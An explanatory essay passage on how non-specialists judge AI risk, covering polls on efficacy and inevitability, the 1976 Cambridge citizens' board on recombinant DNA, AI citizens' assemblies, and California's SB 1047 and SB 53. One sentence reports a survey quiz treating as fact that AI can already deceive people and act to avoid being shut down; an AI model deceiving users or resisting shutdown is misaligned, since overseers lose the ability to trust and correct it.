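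People with low external efficacy may also be right that government does not respond to them. Three-quarters of Americans want safer AI, but The Straits Times reported in September that little federal action had followed, and that the House of Representatives was away until November. Part of the difficulty is that voters who want caution disagree about who should oversee AI, so a politician who wanted to follow their wishes would not know whom to put in charge. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which eight in ten favoured careful development. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

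### The belief that AI will be built anyway

People have little reason to try to influence AI if they think it will develop regardless of what they do. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, asked about "Expert-level AI", meaning systems that work independently at the level of skilled human experts. Of the adults surveyed, 56% thought that nobody should ever develop such AI, or that nobody should develop it until it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. But 75% expected somebody to develop it, and about half expected this to happen with minimal safeguards.

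The survey also tested people with 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 86% expected Expert-level AI, compared with 59% of those with low scores. If expecting Expert-level AI is a sign of resignation, people who know more about AI seem to be more resigned. But the quiz's correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who already believed that AI was powerful and hard to stop would have scored well for that reason alone.

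People who merely described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more likely than others to think that something would prevent AI from far surpassing humans. Of this group, 36% thought so, compared with 15% of the high scorers. They were also among the keenest on unrestricted development.

People can expect AI to arrive and still think they can influence it, just as someone can expect a new motorway and still campaign over its route. The survey question also followed a statement that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on Expert-level AI, which may have made its arrival seem more certain. Talk of inevitability might weaken people's sense of control, but a single poll can't separate that effect from the effect of watching companies build more powerful systems every year. To test it, researchers could randomly assign people to read an article that treats advanced AI as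 inevitable or one that treats it as a choice, then ask both groups the standard efficacy questions.

Theusch is right that he can't control AI by himself, and neither can any other voter, which is why the efficacy questions ask about "people like me." If the millions who share his worries each conclude from their own lack of influence that nothing can be done, politicians will hear mostly from the companies.

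## What non-specialists decide when given time and evidence

Pollsters give people a few seconds to answer a question about AI, but a city or university can give a group of residents weeks or months to question experts before answering. One of the earliest such groups dealt with genetics. Distinguished scientists disagreed about whether a new technology might start an epidemic, and people without their training had to make a decision. Their problem was similar to that of the forum commenter who couldn't tell which AI experts to believe.

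### A citizens' court on genetic engineering

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Scientists usually put this DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and critics feared that an altered strain would escape and infect people. On 23 June the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, published safety guidelines. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4, the most secure, and Harvard wanted a P3.

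The city council opened hearings on the same day. Mayor Alfred Vellucci asked the scientists to guarantee that there was no risk, which nobody could do. According to Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne assured the council that no such experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. Councillor David Clem asked what Ptashne would do if one did.

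Clem later said he soon realized he couldn't evaluate the scientific risk, so he looked at how the scientists had arrived at their guidelines. He objected that people with an interest in an activity shouldn't regulate it. This indirect assessment is close to what Johnson later recommended to a judge in the collider case. Vellucci used a cruder rule: since Nobel laureates disagreed, he said, he would have to decide as a layman, and he would side with the dissenters. That rule would stop almost any new technology, because most have at least one eminent opponent.

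The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports, and later extended it by three months. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Sullivan explained his choice of members in a letter to the councillors (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral members because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of biologists. The council had the problem only because biologists disagreed, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find a knowledgeable one who hadn't already taken a side.

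So he asked residents from different parts of the city. They included a former mayor who was in business, a structural engineer, a nun from a Catholic hospital, a nurse who was also a social worker, and a doctor certified in infectious diseases. Cambridge Day also lists a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, and reports that no member had done biological research. Accounts of the board's size range from seven to nine members. The board was not a random sample of Cambridge, since several members knew a good deal about medicine, and one, Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University, sympathised with a group of scientists who had campaigned against the laboratory.

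The board worked like a jury and met twice a week for about four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. Members cross-examined experts from both sides. They could also hire consultants and ask the universities for their laboratory plans. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, writes that they wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. That standard is much stricter than the one most regulators use, but less strict than Vellucci's demand for zero risk.

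In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories, under the NIH guidelines and some extra rules. The most important extra rule required P3 experiments to use weakened *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory, a precaution known as EK2. Vellucci proposed a complete ban instead. When that failed, he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's plan, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

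The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) put the rules into law. Universities had to train all laboratory staff, test the altered organisms for antibiotic resistance, and try to find out whether any survived in workers' guts. A new city committee would inspect the laboratories. Anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the building. The ordinance banned experiments that needed more protection than P3 and EK2 together.

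### How well the board understood the science

George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, said the board had done a "highly successful job educating itself". Dalton reported at the time in *DNA, Eventually* that Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, was also impressed. Wald's praise is stronger evidence because he had just lost the dispute.

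Meselson's one reservation was that the EK2 rule was stricter than necessary, because he thought it made the P3 laboratories safe enough for P4 experiments. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who by then chaired the board, answered that regulators might soon allow some P4 experiments in P3 laboratories, and that the extra precaution would cause researchers little trouble. The board had taken the idea for the rule from a University of Michigan study, so its members only had to recognise a good safeguard that experts had proposed. Levy concedes that a novice may be able to do this, which is easier than inventing a safeguard.

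David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, disagreed that the trouble was small. He complained to his university that the ordinance forbade work that the NIH allowed. The board argued in its report that its members had an advantage over scientists here, because fear of losing grants or good researchers had never influenced their discussions. That made them more independent, but losing research is a real harm, and a board that never discusses it has not considered the whole decision.

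Nobody tested what the members knew, and compliments at a public meeting are weak evidence of it. The later record doesn't show much about their judgment either. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA research anywhere, but that is as consistent with a careless approval as with a careful one, since laboratories in other cities followed looser rules and caused no disaster. The geneticist George Church, who worked at Harvard at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had concentrated on accidents and ignored the possibility of deliberate misuse. Sullivan had asked the board about harm to public health within the city, and it may have answered that question well while missing a danger the question didn't cover.

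One former member spoke at a public hearing in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory nearby. She introduced herself as "Mrs. Average Citizen" and complained that industry was once again coming to an uninformed population. If she meant the name literally, months of questioning scientists hadn't made her feel like an expert. She may also have thought an average citizen would get more sympathy.

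### Why the city listened

The board could only advise, but its advice mattered because the council had committed to making a decision and could enforce it. Harvard couldn't build without the city's permission, and Massachusetts law gave towns broad authority over public health.

Researchers could still go elsewhere. Harvard biologists borrowed laboratory space at MIT and in New York, and Walter Gilbert, who was worried about delays, took his gene-cloning experiments to a British government laboratory at Porton Down. But when biotechnology companies began looking for sites a few years later, Cambridge's strict rules became an advantage. According to an internal document quoted by Scheffler, Biogen preferred Cambridge partly because the battle there was over, while nobody knew what neighbouring cities would do. Another company, the Genetics Institute, had picked a site in Somerville, which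 had no such rules. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, the city began to consider a ban, and the company dropped the site.

Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* links the Cambridge case to present decisions about AI. The comparison is more encouraging about what residents can learn than about their power. A genetics laboratory that moved away took most of the local danger with it, but if a city refuses to host a data centre, the company can train the same model in another state and still sell it to the city's residents.

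### Citizens' panels on AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually chosen by lot, who hear experts and then write recommendations together. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, let participants discuss the subject and question experts, and then survey them again to see whether their answers have changed.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on an assembly that the centre, part of a Swiss technical university, ran with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The organisers selected 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland at random and surveyed another 734. The assembly produced 20 proposals, mainly about privacy, transparency and keeping AI under meaningful human control. The centre describes the result as a compass for policymakers, who are not required to follow it.

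*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on proposals from Colorado's AI law. The law covers systems it calls high-risk, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, rather than chatbots. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado, and the organisers compared them with control groups. A scandal about hiring software that month would probably have changed opinions in the control groups too, so a change found only among the participants is more likely to come from the discussion.

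The Colorado group is too small for precise estimates. Even if its members were a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about seven for the national group. A rise from 50% to 60% in Colorado might therefore be weak evidence about opinion in the state as a whole.

In an earlier experiment with a control group, Sveinung Arnesen, James Fishkin and colleagues had people discuss the use of AI in particular official decisions. According to the summary in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, the main finding was that participants became more supportive of using AI in these decisions once they knew more about the cases. The Harvard audience that listened to Nate Soares became more worried after an hour. The two results are compatible, because the first group learned about specific uses and the second about extinction.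 They suggest that "informed opinion" about AI could be more or less favourable depending on which subject the organisers choose.

None of these three subjects is much like the question the Cambridge board faced. A person who has applied for a loan may know how it feels to be refused without an explanation and can draw on that to judge a rule about loan software, but nobody has comparable experience of a superintelligence. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that supporters of public deliberation need to look closely at which questions about AI suit an assembly. The Cambridge case suggests that a question about catastrophe can be suitable if it is narrow. "May Harvard do this experiment in this building, under these rules?" has a practical answer. The nearest equivalent for AI might be whether a company may release a particular model after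 particular tests, and an assembly could spend 75 hours on that more usefully than on whether AI will end the world.

### Who chooses the witnesses, and who turns up

The people who organise a panel decide what it discusses and whom it hears. A centre for AI research ran the Swiss assembly, and participants in the Stanford poll considered a law that politicians had already written. A critic of AI might have preferred a different question, though neither fact shows that the organisers were unfair. The best protection is probably to let opponents choose some of the witnesses, and to let the panel call its own, as the Cambridge board could.

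A group recruited by random invitation can still be unrepresentative, because people can refuse. Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people, of whom 4,000 are worried about AI. If 6% of the worried people and 3% of the rest accept, 240 worried people and 180 others will volunteer. Worried people would then be 57% of the volunteers, though they were only 40% of those invited. Organisers can choose among the volunteers to match the public's age and education, but they can match its attitudes only if they ask volunteers about them beforehand. A control group doesn't remove this bias if its members also volunteered.

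Some events don't try to represent the public. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day meeting, which the organisers called a stakeholder assembly, of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, community groups and the wider public. Such a group may give useful advice, and its members may be better placed to act on it, but its conclusions aren't evidence of what ordinary people think when they have time to consider the subject.

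### Whether people learn or just follow each other

A panel's opinions could change because members understand the subject better, or because the most confident members persuade the others. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examined what participants said during deliberations and how group opinion moved afterwards. Groups tended to move towards positions that speakers had supported, and this connection was stronger when speakers justified their positions well, but no stronger when their arguments were new.

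This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that reasons had some influence. But the finding is a correlation, and a well-justified argument can still have a false premise. The result for new arguments could also be a problem, because someone who notices a flaw that everybody else has missed is making a new argument, and it seems the group may give it no extra attention. Longer panels have a better chance of dealing with this than one-day panels, since their members can take the point to an expert the following week.

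Deliberation may also raise confidence less than its supporters hope. In 2005 the political scientist Michael Morrell reported experiments in which face-to-face deliberation made people feel more able to deliberate again but didn't raise their general sense of political competence. If that holds for AI, a panel member might feel more able to join another panel but no more able to write to a legislator.

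People might conclude that panels achieve nothing if a government doesn't treat their proposals as it promised. In 2019 President Macron set up a convention of 150 French citizens on climate change and promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but his government then rejected some of them and weakened others. Making that promise was worse than making none. A government can have good reasons to reject a panel's advice, since voters didn't elect the panel and can't remove it, but it should say in advance what it will do with the advice.

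### California's legislators and SB 1047

Most elected politicians are non-specialists too. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while LeCun and Ng opposed it, so the legislators faced the same split among experts as the forum commenter.

*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that the bill would have required developers to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to turn off models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Michigan Public (2024) reports that legislators passed the bill overwhelmingly. The vote doesn't show that most of them agreed with Hinton about extinction, since a legislator could believe the danger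 was merely possible and still consider an off switch a reasonable requirement.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the amount of computation used to build them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he worried about holding back innovation.

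The only technical question in Newsom's argument is whether a small model can be as dangerous as a large one. If it can, one remedy would be for the law to cover small models too. To justify having no law instead, Newsom also had to claim that a partial law would be worse than none, perhaps because people would relax or politicians would consider the matter closed. That is a prediction about people, and a non-specialist can judge it as well as a programmer can. The harm to innovation is a question for economists, though they may not be able to answer it.

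The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, didn't reply with a technical argument either. According to Legal Dive, he said the veto left companies building a powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* quotes him calling the veto a setback for the oversight of massive corporations. Newsom and Wiener could have disagreed about the bill even if they had the same view of everything a neural network can do.

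Newsom had written that any Californian law must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he asked a group of experts for advice. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Sullivan had refused to put biologists on the Cambridge board because they had already taken sides, but Newsom accepted an adviser who had done so in exchange for more expertise. The group's 2025 report still favoured more openness from AI companies, including whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents.

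In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers now have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law protects employees who report risks, and companies that break its rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation. It leaves out SB 1047's off-switch requirement and liability provisions. In October 2025 Newsom also signed SB 243, which sets rules for companion chatbots, such as having a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

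SB 53 still uses the amount of computation to decide which models it covers, though it has officials recommend updates to its definitions. Newsom signed it even though his best-known objection to the first bill was to much the same feature, so that objection can't have been decisive on its own. The biggest difference between the two bills was how much they required of the companies.
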